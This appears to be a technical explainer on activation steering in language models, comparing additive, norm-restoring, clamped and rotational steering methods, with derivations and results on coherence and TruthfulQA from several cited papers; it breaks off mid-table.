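# Steering language models without breaking their text: norm-preserving, rotational and post-normalisation methods

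## What adding a steering vector does to a model's activations

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each point in its computation, by a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many properties of text, such as whether a review is favourable or a statement is true, seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space. Moving activations along such a direction tends to strengthen that property in the output. Researchers have used this to change a model's tone, truthfulness, persona and readiness to refuse requests.

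A weak steering vector has no visible effect on the text, while a strong one makes the model repeat itself, mix languages or produce nonsense. Many proposed remedies start from the fact that adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its norm, or length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Some methods therefore restore the original norm after the addition. Others rotate the activation, remove a direction from it, or make the edit at a different place in the network. Judging these methods requires knowing what plain addition does inside the model, which takes some background on the architecture.

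### The residual stream and the normaliser

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token on its own. Neither block replaces the activation it reads. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that a token's activation is a running sum of everything written so far: the residual stream. For Qwen-2.5, a family of open models, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the layer as

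$$\hat h_l = h_l + \text{Attention}_l(\text{RMSNorm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \text{MLP}_l(\text{RMSNorm}(\hat h_l)).$$

Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so this layout is called "pre-norm". The model normalises the stream itself only once, at the end, just before converting it into next-token probabilities.

Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use the same normaliser, as Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out. It is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation:

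$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\odot g.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, and $g$ is a learned gain, with one multiplier per entry. The division puts every activation on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, and the gain then stretches that sphere into a fixed ellipsoid. The stretching matters mostly for edits made after the normaliser. Doubling $x$ leaves the output unchanged. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries and otherwise works the same way.

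So an activation's norm doesn't affect the update the next block computes. But it strongly affects how much adding that update changes the activation, because the same update is larger relative to a short vector than to a long one.

### One coefficient, many effects

Suppose the aim is to make a model's film reviews more favourable. The usual recipe collects a few hundred favourable texts and a few hundred unfavourable ones, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts. Dividing the difference by its own length gives a unit vector, the steering direction:

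$$s = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_-\rVert}.$$

Additive steering replaces each activation $x$ with $x + \alpha s$, usually in the residual stream. Some papers use the raw difference between the means as $s$, without rescaling it, so a coefficient of 2 can change the activations far more in one paper than in another.

How far has the push moved a given token? A natural measure is the concept score, the cosine of the angle between the activation and $s$. Write $c$ for the score before steering, $\gamma$ for the score after it and $r = \alpha/\lVert x\rVert$ for the size of the push relative to the activation. Then

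$$\gamma = \frac{c + r}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}.$$

The coefficient affects the concept score only through $r$. Take a token with $c = 0.1$ and a coefficient of 5. If the activation has norm 10, its concept score rises to 0.52. If it has norm 100, the score rises only to 0.15, and reaching 0.52 would take a coefficient of 50. The result also depends on the starting alignment. At norm 10, a token that begins at $c = -0.3$ ends at 0.21. Using one $\alpha$ for a whole text therefore steers nearly every token with a different strength. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), which compares six steering operations, also shows that the score plain addition achieves varies from token to token with norm and alignment.

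### Why norms grow with depth

Differences of this size are common between layers. Vu and Nguyen plotted the norms of activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that they tend to grow from layer to layer, at a rate they describe as exponential. They conclude that tuning an additive coefficient is brittle, because a value that suits one layer can be much too weak or too strong at another.

The norm grows because each layer adds its output to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers a simple model in which every layer writes an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so after $L$ layers the stream has a typical norm of $\sqrt L$. After 25 layers the norm is 5, and the next layer would have to write a vector of about length 5 to overwrite the stream's contents. If layers scale up their writes in proportion to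 the norm, growth becomes exponential. For example, if each layer writes a vector 30% as long as the current stream and at right angles to it, the norm is multiplied by $\sqrt{1.09}$, or about 1.044, at each layer and more than triples over 28 layers.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, note that updates in real models often point partly in the same direction as the residual stream, which makes its norm grow faster. In their training runs, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a variant designed to separate magnitude from direction. They consider this growth a structural flaw because it leaves late layers with little influence on the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports measurements consistent with this in Llama 3.1 70B, where the size of each layer's update relative to the stream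 drops sharply near the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) disputes that the growth is a defect. It examined 16 pre-trained language models and found that the learned gains of their normalisers grow and rotate regularly from layer to layer, with about 99% of dimensions following a single trajectory. It interprets the gains as encoding depth. The training method built on that idea widens the residual stream further and still reaches lower loss than competing methods. The dispute matters little for steering, because under either interpretation each layer's weights suit the norms that normally occur at that depth, and adding a steering vector can push a token's norm well outside that range.

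### What the next block reads

For a small edit, calculus gives the effect of the normaliser. Leaving the gain aside, the derivative (Jacobian) of RMSNorm at $x$ is

$$J(x) = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

The bracketed term removes the part of the edit parallel to $x$, and the factor in front divides the rest by the norm. *Chaos in reason* (2026) and *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) both derive this matrix. The second paper also bounds the error, which grows with the square of the edit's size relative to the activation.

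The formula removes the component of the edit $\alpha s$ along $x$, which has length $\alpha c$ (taking $c$ as positive), and keeps the component at right angles to $x$, which has length $\alpha\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The activation therefore turns by about $\alpha\sqrt{1-c^2}/\lVert x\rVert$ radians. For the token of norm 100, this predicts a turn of 2.85 degrees, and the true turn is 2.83. For the token of norm 10, it predicts 28.5 degrees, but the true turn is 25.4, so the approximation is already less accurate when the edit is half as long as the activation.

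Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that the output of the gated MLP used in most recent models also changes in proportion to a small change in its input, up to a second-order error. In the weak regime, doubling a token's norm therefore halves the angle through which steering rotates its activation and roughly halves the resulting change in the next MLP's output.

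Strong steering is a different matter. As $\alpha$ grows, the original activation becomes a negligible part of the sum, and

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x + \alpha s) \to \sqrt d\, s\odot g,$$

an expression in which $x$ no longer appears. Every steered token tends toward the same input for the next block. The convergence sets in early. Take two activations of norm 10 that are at right angles to each other and to $s$. Before steering the cosine between them is 0. At $\alpha = 5$ it is 0.2, at $\alpha = 10$ it is 0.5, and at $\alpha = 30$ it is 0.9. Attention works by comparing tokens through their normalised activations, and tokens that have become near copies of one another leave it little to compare except their positions.

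### What later blocks write

The second side effect concerns the norm. Suppose the edit happens at layer $\ell$. Because every later block only adds to the stream, the stream at the end of the network is

$$h^{(\ell)} + \alpha s + R(\alpha),$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later blocks write. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. The reason is the normaliser again. Its output can never be longer than $\sqrt d$ times the largest gain, so each block receives an input of limited size. With fixed weights, an input of limited size yields an update of limited size, and the number of blocks is finite.

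The steering term has no such upper bound. The last normaliser divides the whole sum by its norm, so the later blocks' share of the result shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the next-token probabilities come to depend only on $s$ and not on the prompt.

At ordinary strengths, steering dilutes what later blocks write to the stream. If a later block writes a vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream of norm 10, the activation turns by 27 degrees. If the same token is first steered with $\alpha = 50$ and $c = 0.1$, its norm rises to 52, and the same write turns it by only 5.5 degrees. The later blocks will write something different after steering because they read a different direction, but what they write is still limited in size and is added to a much longer vector.

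Figliolia and Millidge explain why later pre-norm blocks cannot easily compensate for a larger norm by writing larger updates. The normaliser discards each token's norm before the block reads it, so the block's weights can match the size of the stream only on average over tokens. Additive steering creates tokens with unusually large norms, but these still get updates of ordinary size.

The two side effects need different fixes. Shrinking the steered activation back to norm 10 would restore the full effect of later additions to the residual stream. It would not make steered tokens less alike, because the next block normalises its input and so receives the same values at either norm.

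Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested strong steering on eleven language models, with coefficients in multiples of the raw difference between means. At a coefficient of 200, the ten most likely next tokens for the concept "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", as we would expect if the steering vector alone determined the output. They also measured cross-entropy, the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the true next token, on a million tokens of web text. It rose in a U shape on both sides of zero, then levelled off at large coefficients, which is consistent with an output that no longer depends on the input. For a simplified model without normalisers, they prove that the increase in loss near zero is proportional to the square of the coefficient $\alpha$, so small coefficients raise the loss only slightly.

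The same simplified model predicts that most words belonging to the target concept first become more likely and then less likely, as a handful of tokens come to dominate the output probabilities. This also happened in the real models. With some layers and concepts, the dominant token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated.

### The collapse, as measured

Later comparisons of steering methods rely on a few measures of text coherence, all of which miss some problems.

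- Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model, normally the unsteered one, assigns to each token of the text; lower means more predictable.
- N-gram repetition is the share of short word sequences in an output that have already occurred in it.
- Compression ratio compares the size of a text before and after file compression, since repetitive text shrinks more.
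- Judged coherence is a score that a second language model gives the output for making sense.

*Selective Steering* (2026) uses the second and third of these, and also checks that the output stays in one language. The clearest account of the collapse uses the fourth. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward and away from six personas, including humorous, passionate and defeatist ones. They computed each steering vector as a difference of means between answers given under system prompts that asked for the trait and answers given under prompts that asked for its opposite. They added multiples of the raw vector to the residual stream at every token of the response, at layer 20 of Qwen (layer 16 for one persona) and layer 16 of Llama. They tested each trait on 200 samples and averaged the results over five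 runs.

GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A coherence score of 0 means the text is not valid English, and 50 means it rambles. Three human annotators compared pairs of answers and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini about which was more coherent in 92% of cases. Each pair had one answer scoring above 80 and one scoring 10 to 30, so the check supports large differences in score but does not test small ones.

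Izawa and colleagues show the averages only as curves, but they also print individual answers from Qwen with their scores. In these examples, the persona is already requested in the system prompt, and steering amplifies it.

| Coefficient | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Defeatist: trait | Defeatist: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
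| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

These are single samples, so the exact values mean little, but coherence clearly fell under strong steering. At a coefficient of 1.0, the humorous answer, which was about recycling, gained three points of humour and lost more than thirty of coherence. By 2.0 it was repeating the word "like" in a loop and its humour score was falling too, so past a certain strength, more steering produced less of the trait. The defeatist answer stayed coherent at higher coefficients, but its coherence still ended below 40. A passionate answer scored 91.9 for coherence at a coefficient of 1.0 and 18.8 at 2.5.

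When the experimenters added the vector to amplify a trait, coherence failed at smaller coefficients and fell more steeply than when they subtracted it to suppress the trait. This held for all six personas in both models. Under suppression, coherence began to fail only at excessive coefficients. Izawa and colleagues attribute the difference to amplified personas lying further from the text the model normally produces. Changes in the activation's norm could also contribute. If an activation starts with a positive concept score, adding any amount of $s$ lengthens it, whereas subtracting $s$ shortens it until $\alpha$ reaches $c\lVert x\rVert$. Amplification would then do more damage than suppression to tokens that already carry the trait, but less to tokens that start with a negative score.

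They suspect that the collapse as a whole comes from what the vector contains rather than from norms. A vector taken from the residual stream, which accumulates the outputs of all earlier blocks, may carry a lot of material unrelated to the persona, and steering would amplify that too. To test this, they steered only three attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) in one layer of each model. They compared sites by the highest average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen, starting from the neutral prompt, this score was 17.8 when steering the residual stream after the MLP and 60.7 when steering the three heads. Across both models, steering the heads scored highest in 20 of 24 conditions. They swept coefficients separately for each site, so a badly chosen strength probably doesn't explain the gap. Some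 of the damage probably comes from the vector's contents, and correcting the norm would not remove that part.

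## Restoring the original norm after adding a vector

The simplest remedy for norm growth is to undo it. After adding the steering vector, the procedure shrinks or stretches the result until it has the length the activation had before. For each token it takes three steps:

1. Record the norm $r = \lVert x\rVert$.
2. Add the steering vector to get $y = x + \alpha s$.
3. Multiply $y$ by $r/\lVert y\rVert$.

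In one line, the rescaled activation is

$$x' = r\,\frac{x + \alpha s}{\lVert x + \alpha s\rVert}.$$

If a token's activation has norm 10 and a concept score of 0.1, its component along $s$ has length 1 and its component at right angles to $s$ has length 9.95. Steering with a coefficient of 5 adds $5s$, which raises the component along $s$ to 6 and leaves the other component unchanged, so the new norm is $\sqrt{6^2 + 9.95^2} = 11.62$. Rescaling to the original norm multiplies the activation by $10/11.62 = 0.861$, which reduces the components to 5.16 along $s$ and 8.56 at right angles to it. The concept score is 0.52 both before and after rescaling, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction.

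Each token gets back its own norm, which matters because norms vary widely between tokens. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* measured their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) at the layer three quarters of the way through each of seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 11% among generated tokens but 479% among all the tokens of a prompt. In Qwen and Llama models, the first token of a prompt has a far larger norm than the rest. Forcing every token to the layer's average norm would therefore drastically change some of them.

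### What rescaling changes

The normaliser removes scale, so the next block receives the same input whether or not $x + \alpha s$ is rescaled. If the edit comes at the end of a layer, rescaling does not change the update that the next attention block computes for any token.

The first difference appears when the model adds that update to the residual stream. An update of length 5 at right angles to the activation would turn the unrescaled activation, of norm 11.62, by 23 degrees and the rescaled one, of norm 10, by 27 degrees. The MLP block then receives slightly different directions in the two cases, and the two computations diverge from there. Rescaling thus prevents the dilution of later writes but does not change the immediate effect of the edit.

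We therefore expect rescaling to make little difference at moderate strengths. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* compared plain and rescaled addition on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets, after tuning both methods to the same average concept score. The two methods had similar task results and similar perplexity on Wikipedia text across the range of scores. The paper concludes that rescaling does not reliably provide stability by itself. All the edits were at one layer, three quarters of the way through the model, so the difference in norm could affect only the last quarter of the layers. Rescaling might matter more after an edit at an early layer.

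Rescaling also matters more when the same edit is repeated. Suppose a user adds $5s$ to the token above at three successive layers, and ignore what the blocks add in between. Without rescaling, the activation ends with 16 along $s$ and 9.95 at right angles to it, a concept score of 0.85. With rescaling after every addition, it ends with 8.91 along $s$ and 4.54 at right angles, a score of 0.89, because each vector after the first is added to a shorter activation and turns it further. A coefficient tuned for plain addition at several layers can therefore be too strong with rescaling.

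### Choosing the coefficient from the target score

Even with rescaling, a single coefficient rotates different tokens' activations by different angles, as it does in plain addition. The coefficient has to vary from token to token to bring them all to the same concept score.

Finding the right value takes only a little algebra. Let $v$ be the unit vector that points along the part of the activation at right angles to $s$. Then

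$$x = r\left(c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,v\right), \qquad x + \alpha s = (rc + \alpha)\,s + r\sqrt{1-c^2}\,v.$$

A vector has concept score $\gamma$ when its component along $s$, divided by its component along $v$, equals $\gamma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. So the condition is

$$\frac{rc + \alpha}{r\sqrt{1-c^2}} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}},$$

which rearranges to

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\; r\sqrt{1-c^2} \;-\; rc.$$

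*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* derives this formula and uses it to steer each token separately. For the token with $r = 10$ and $c = 0.1$, a target of 0.7 needs a coefficient of 8.75. A token with the same norm but $c = -0.3$ needs 12.35, and one with $c = 0.1$ and norm 100 needs 87.5.

If a token scores above the target, the coefficient is negative and the edit weakens the concept. For example, a token of norm 10 with $c = 0.8$ gets a coefficient of about $-2.1$. An edit meant only to strengthen the concept would have to skip such tokens. As the target approaches 1, the coefficient grows without limit, because adding $s$ never removes the part of the activation perpendicular to $s$.

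Without rescaling, the matched addition multiplies the norm by $\sqrt{1-c^2}/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is 1.39 for a target of $\gamma = 0.7$. The table gives the results for several targets, again for a token with norm 10 and $c = 0.1$. Before steering, the token's component perpendicular to $s$ has length 9.95.

| Target score | Coefficient | Norm without rescaling | Length at right angles to $s$ after rescaling |
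|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.13 | 10.4 | 9.54 |
| 0.5 | 4.74 | 11.5 | 8.66 |
| 0.7 | 8.75 | 13.9 | 7.14 |
| 0.9 | 19.54 | 22.8 | 4.36 |

Adding the matched vector and then rescaling gives exactly the same activation as rotating $x$ toward $s$ until its score reaches $\gamma$.

### What rescaling costs

The last column of the table shows how restoring the norm shortens the part of the activation perpendicular to $s$. At a target of 0.7, rescaling reduces the length of this part from $0.995r$ to $0.714r$, whereas plain addition leaves it unchanged. If $s$ represents favourable sentiment in a film review, the perpendicular part holds nearly everything else the model has computed about the token, such as which film the review discusses and where the sentence is going.

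This loss takes effect when the model adds later updates to the stream, but it doesn't change what the next block reads. In an unsteered activation, an update of length 5 is half as long as the content at right angles to $s$. Plain addition keeps that proportion, while rescaling raises it to 70%, so later updates can more easily overwrite the original content.

The comparison reverses when the update is measured against the whole activation. The same update is half as long as either the unsteered or the rescaled activation, but only 36% as long as the activation after plain addition. Rescaling keeps later updates in their usual proportion to the whole stream, while plain addition preserves their proportion to the original content. It isn't clear from the algebra which of these matters more for coherent text, but experiments that vary the norm at a fixed angle suggest that restoring the norm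 exactly can be the worse choice at high concept scores.

### Where the practice came from

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) gives the rescaling formula and credits it to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023), the paper that introduced activation addition. The credit appears to be a mistake, because the algorithm in that paper has no step that restores the norm. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream.

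Turner and colleagues measured how large their edits were. Their "Anger" minus "Calm" steering vector worked well at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) with a coefficient of 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations it modified. They roughly estimated that it determined about 90% of the normalised result. If they had rescaled the sum to the original norm, the original content at those positions would have shrunk to about a tenth of its length, assuming the vector was roughly at right angles to that content.

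The text probably stayed coherent despite such a large edit because the edit was applied to only a few tokens. Turner and colleagues aligned the steering vector with the start of the prompt, so it covered only as many positions as the short contrast prompts did. Later tokens were not edited directly but could still draw on the steered ones through attention. When the experimenters modified the last position of the prompt instead, the syntax reliably broke.

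They also tried a random vector with the same norm as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at coefficient 10. The output changed noticeably but remained about as coherent as the unsteered model's. A very large norm at a few early positions therefore doesn't break the text by itself. But a vector for the topic of weddings produced garbled sentences at coefficient 100. Most later methods steer every generated token, so the model can't draw on unedited tokens in its own output.

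Some steering software also offers rescaling as an option. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_control_reading_vec* (Floyed, 2024) is a module adapted from the public code for representation engineering, a family of methods for reading and controlling a model's activations. The module adds the vector and, if the user turns on the "normalize" setting, rescales each token's activation to its original norm. The setting is off by default.

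Users of this module can attach the edit to a whole layer or to a single attention or MLP block. With a single block, the code restores the norm of that block's update, but the norm of the residual stream can still change because the steered update may point in a different direction. The stream's norm is therefore guaranteed to be preserved only when the edit applies to the stream itself.

The research group Cardiff NLP describes the same option in the documentation for its steering toolkit, Dialz. In *Great work!*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the practitioner jukofyork proposed rescaling for a different purpose, to combine several steering vectors. The sum of vectors that point in similar directions can be unexpectedly long. Two vectors of length 5 add up to length 7.1 if they are at right angles and 9.5 if the cosine between them is 0.8. Restoring the norm stops the activation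 from growing, but the longer sum still turns it further, and the next block receives that larger turn whether or not the norm is restored.

### Testing norm restoration and clamping

Eshraghi and colleagues tested rescaling in combination with other changes to steering. They mainly wanted to know whether steering has to act on every token. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic and to make neutral text sound fearful or sad. They built their steering directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation using a few features from a large learned set. For each task, they took the ten features that best separated texts with the target behaviour from neutral ones and combined them into one unit vector.

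They paired every steering method with three corrections: rescaling, clamping and a repetition penalty. The repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to be chosen again. Clamping limits how much of the steering direction an activation can contain. It computes the projection $p = \langle x', s\rangle$, moves it into a permitted range if it falls outside, and changes the activation to match:

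$$x'' = x' + \left(\text{clamp}(p) - p\right)s.$$

Eshraghi and colleagues clamped the projection to between 0 and 40. This would lower a projection of 60 to 40, raise one of $-3$ to 0, and leave the 5.16 in the worked example unchanged. Clamping can change the concept score, so unlike rescaling, it can weaken the steering. If it changes the projection after rescaling, it also moves the norm away from the restored value.

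The test covered a subset of the toxicity prompts on Gemma-2 2B. Turning the corrections on reduced the steered text's perplexity, as measured by GPT-2, from about 82 to about 30. The share of repeated three-word and four-word sequences fell by roughly a factor of three. For all three measures, the error bars with and without the corrections did not overlap.

Eshraghi and colleagues switched the three corrections on and off together, so we can't tell from the result how much rescaling or clamping contributed. The repetition penalty could explain most of the reduction in repetition, which it targets directly. It is a less obvious explanation for the fall in perplexity, because repetitive text is usually easy for a model to predict.

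They argue that the gains did not come from weaker steering, since they applied the same steering in both conditions. But they give no toxicity scores for either condition, and clamping can partly reverse the change that steering makes. Clamping may therefore have improved fluency partly by weakening the steering.

All their other experiments kept the corrections on, yet perplexity and repetition still rose sharply in both models once the steering coefficient passed a certain point. The best coefficients also still differed between the models, at 2 to 2.5 for Llama and 30 to 35 for Gemma. Both results fit the algebra, since rescaling leaves the next block's input unchanged and doesn't make one coefficient suit activations of different sizes.

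Even with the corrections in place, perplexity and repetition in Gemma fell as the share of steered tokens fell. In Llama, steering a random half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity, but the emotion tasks required steering about 70% of tokens to keep three quarters of the effect.

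## Rotating each activation toward the target direction

Instead of adding a vector and correcting the length afterwards, a method can turn the activation directly. An activation $x$ and the steering direction $s$ are two arrows from the same origin, so unless they are parallel they define a single flat plane. Turning $x$ toward $s$ within that plane raises its concept score by the shortest route and leaves its length alone. With $r$ for the norm of $x$ and $v$ for the unit vector along its remaining content, at right angles to $s$, the activation that reaches a score of $\gamma$ is

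$$y = r\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; v\right).$$

A token with a score of 0.1 starts 84.3 degrees from $s$. To reach a score of 0.7 it turns to 45.6 degrees.

Each token has its own $v$, so each one turns in a different plane. In a film review, the remaining content of a token about the plot differs from that of a token about the lead actor, and each keeps its own. (Vu and Nguyen instead rotate within one plane that all tokens share.)

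Matched addition gives $y$ multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c^2}/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, so rescaling its result to the original norm produces exactly $y$. Addition followed by rescaling can therefore reach every activation that rotation can, except one rotated fully onto $s$. Rotation makes the strength easier to set, because the user chooses an angle instead of a coefficient that depends on the token's norm.

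### Householder Pseudo-Rotation

In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) argued for rotation after observing that activations in the same layer of three chat models had roughly the same norm, whether they came from true or false answers. They studied only the answer tokens, which excludes the prompt's first token, whose activation has an unusually large norm. They interpreted an activation's direction as representing its meaning and its norm as representing intensity. On this view, a small steering vector barely changes behaviour, while a large one makes the norms inconsistent.

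They illustrated the dilemma with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In Llama2-7B-Chat, a coefficient of 15 changed whether the model's choice was correct on 8.6% of questions. A coefficient of 200 did so on 34.2%, but it turned more right answers wrong (20.1%) than wrong answers right (14.2%). The change in norm may not have caused this harm, because the larger coefficient also changed the activations' directions much more.

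Their own method works as follows at each edited layer:

1. A linear probe classifies the activation as true or false. The probe is a weight vector with no constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin.
2. If the probe classifies the activation as true, the method leaves it unchanged.
3. Otherwise, a Householder reflection mirrors the activation across the boundary. This flips the sign of the component along the probe's weight vector and keeps everything else.
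4. A small neural network predicts an angle, and the method turns the original activation through that angle, in the plane containing it and its mirror image.

Let $\dot x$ be the mirror image, $\psi$ the angle between $x$ and $\dot x$, and $\varphi$ the predicted angle. The result is

$$x' = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\psi}\,\dot x + \frac{\sin(\psi-\varphi)}{\sin\psi}\,x.$$

The reflection determines only the plane and direction of the rotation. Since $x$ and $\dot x$ differ by a multiple of the probe's weight vector, $x$ and that vector span the plane. This is the same per-token plane as before, with a trained direction in place of the difference between means. For example, an activation with a score of $-0.3$ starts 107.5 degrees from the probe's direction, and its mirror image is at 72.5 degrees. If the network predicts a rotation of 60 degrees, the activation passes its mirror image and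 stops at 47.5 degrees, with a score of 0.68.

Pham and Nguyen trained the probe and the angle network together, separately for each layer, on pairs of true and false answers. The network learned to output the angle between the activations of a false answer and its true counterpart, and to output zero for activations from true answers. They then edited activations in the five layers whose probes were most accurate.

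The main measure was MC1, the share of questions on which the model rates a correct answer as most likely. It rose from 29.6% to 51.8% in Llama2-7B-Chat and from 36.4% to 52.3% in Llama3-8B-Instruct. ITI reached 33.7% and 39.9% on the same two models. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, MC1 rose by less than one percentage point, well within the standard error of about 2.5 points. With the reflection alone and no predicted angle, all three models stayed near their unsteered scores, so moving activations to the "true" side of the boundary was not enough to improve MC1 substantially.

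Training by itself doesn't explain the gain either. Pham and Nguyen also trained a network to predict the whole difference vector and added its output to the activation. This gave 33.7% in Llama2 and made the other two models worse. That network's task was harder, though, because it had to predict thousands of numbers, while the rotation needs only one.

The method barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 13.72 compared with 13.71 for Llama2, while ITI raised it to 14.20 at a coefficient of 15 and to 134 at 50. The probe and the angle network can both leave an activation unchanged, and such a small difference suggests that the method hardly edited the activations for this text. The result may therefore reveal little about fluency under strong rotation.

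### Spherical Steering

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) drops the trained parts. Its target is the usual difference-of-means direction $s$, computed from the last token of questions followed by true or false answers. It treats the opposite direction, $-s$, as the direction of false answers.

If $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and $s$, the method removes a fraction $t$ of it:

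$$x' = r\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{x}{r} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, s\right).$$

This is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which came from computer animation and moves the activation along a geodesic, the shortest path on a sphere. The new angle is $(1-t)\theta$, so the result equals $y$ with $\gamma = \cos((1-t)\theta)$. A fixed $t$ doesn't give every token the same concept score. With $t = 0.5$, a token that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.74, and one that starts at $-0.3$ ends at 0.59. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* uses the name "Spherical Steering" for a different rule, which sends every token to the same $\gamma$ and has no gate. Its results therefore don't transfer directly to the method of You and colleagues.

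The gate decides how far each token turns. It borrows its form from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions on a sphere. With concept score $c$, the gate gives the true and false directions the weights

$$p_T = \frac{e^{\kappa c}}{e^{\kappa c}+e^{-\kappa c}}, \qquad p_F = 1 - p_T,$$

and takes their difference, $\delta = p_F - p_T = -\tanh(\kappa c)$. The fraction is then

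$$t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \delta \le \beta,\\[2pt] \alpha\,\dfrac{\delta-\beta}{1-\beta} & \text{if } \delta > \beta.\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the angle that the method may remove (not the additive coefficient of earlier formulas). The threshold $\beta$ sets how far an activation must lean toward the false direction before the method acts, and $\kappa$ sets how abruptly the gate opens. You et al. suggest fixing $\kappa$ at 20 and tuning $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

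At that value the gate is close to an on-off switch. The table uses $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.3$, which gave the best multiple-choice accuracy in their test of the gate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Score before | Fraction of the angle removed | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| −0.10 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

A token that starts at 0 stays there, while one that starts at $-0.1$ ends up much higher. The gate leaves unchanged the tokens that need no correction by its measure, but it also sharply separates neighbouring tokens that started with almost the same value.

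To choose layers, You and colleagues recommend starting with a sweep at a very low threshold and a moderate strength of about 0.3, then tuning $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately at the promising layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, editing three layers instead of one raised MC1 only from 45.4% to 47.1%, but it raised the share of free-form answers that a judge model rated informative from 62.9% to 92.7%. With four layers, MC1 fell to 41.4%.

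### The ten-point gain

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The baselines were ITI, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA, which simply adds a difference of means), SADI-HEAD (which rescales entries of attention-head outputs according to the input) and a prompt with five worked examples. Two judge models rated the free-form answers to TruthfulQA for truth and informativeness, and the main generation score is the rate of true answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones. The multiple-choice column averages MC1 and two related measures. All figures are percentages.

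| Model | Method | Multiple choice | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Unsteered | 38.2 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| | Five examples | 42.1 | 89.2 | 43.7 | 38.9 |
| | ITI | 42.0 | 89.7 | 45.0 | 40.3 |
| | CAA | 40.5 | 84.6 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| | SADI-HEAD | 41.7 | 80.3 | 63.7 | 51.2 |
| | Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 82.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen | Unsteered | 39.2 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
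| | Five examples | 46.3 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 76.9 |
| | ITI | 43.1 | 99.6 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| | CAA | 43.2 | 99.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
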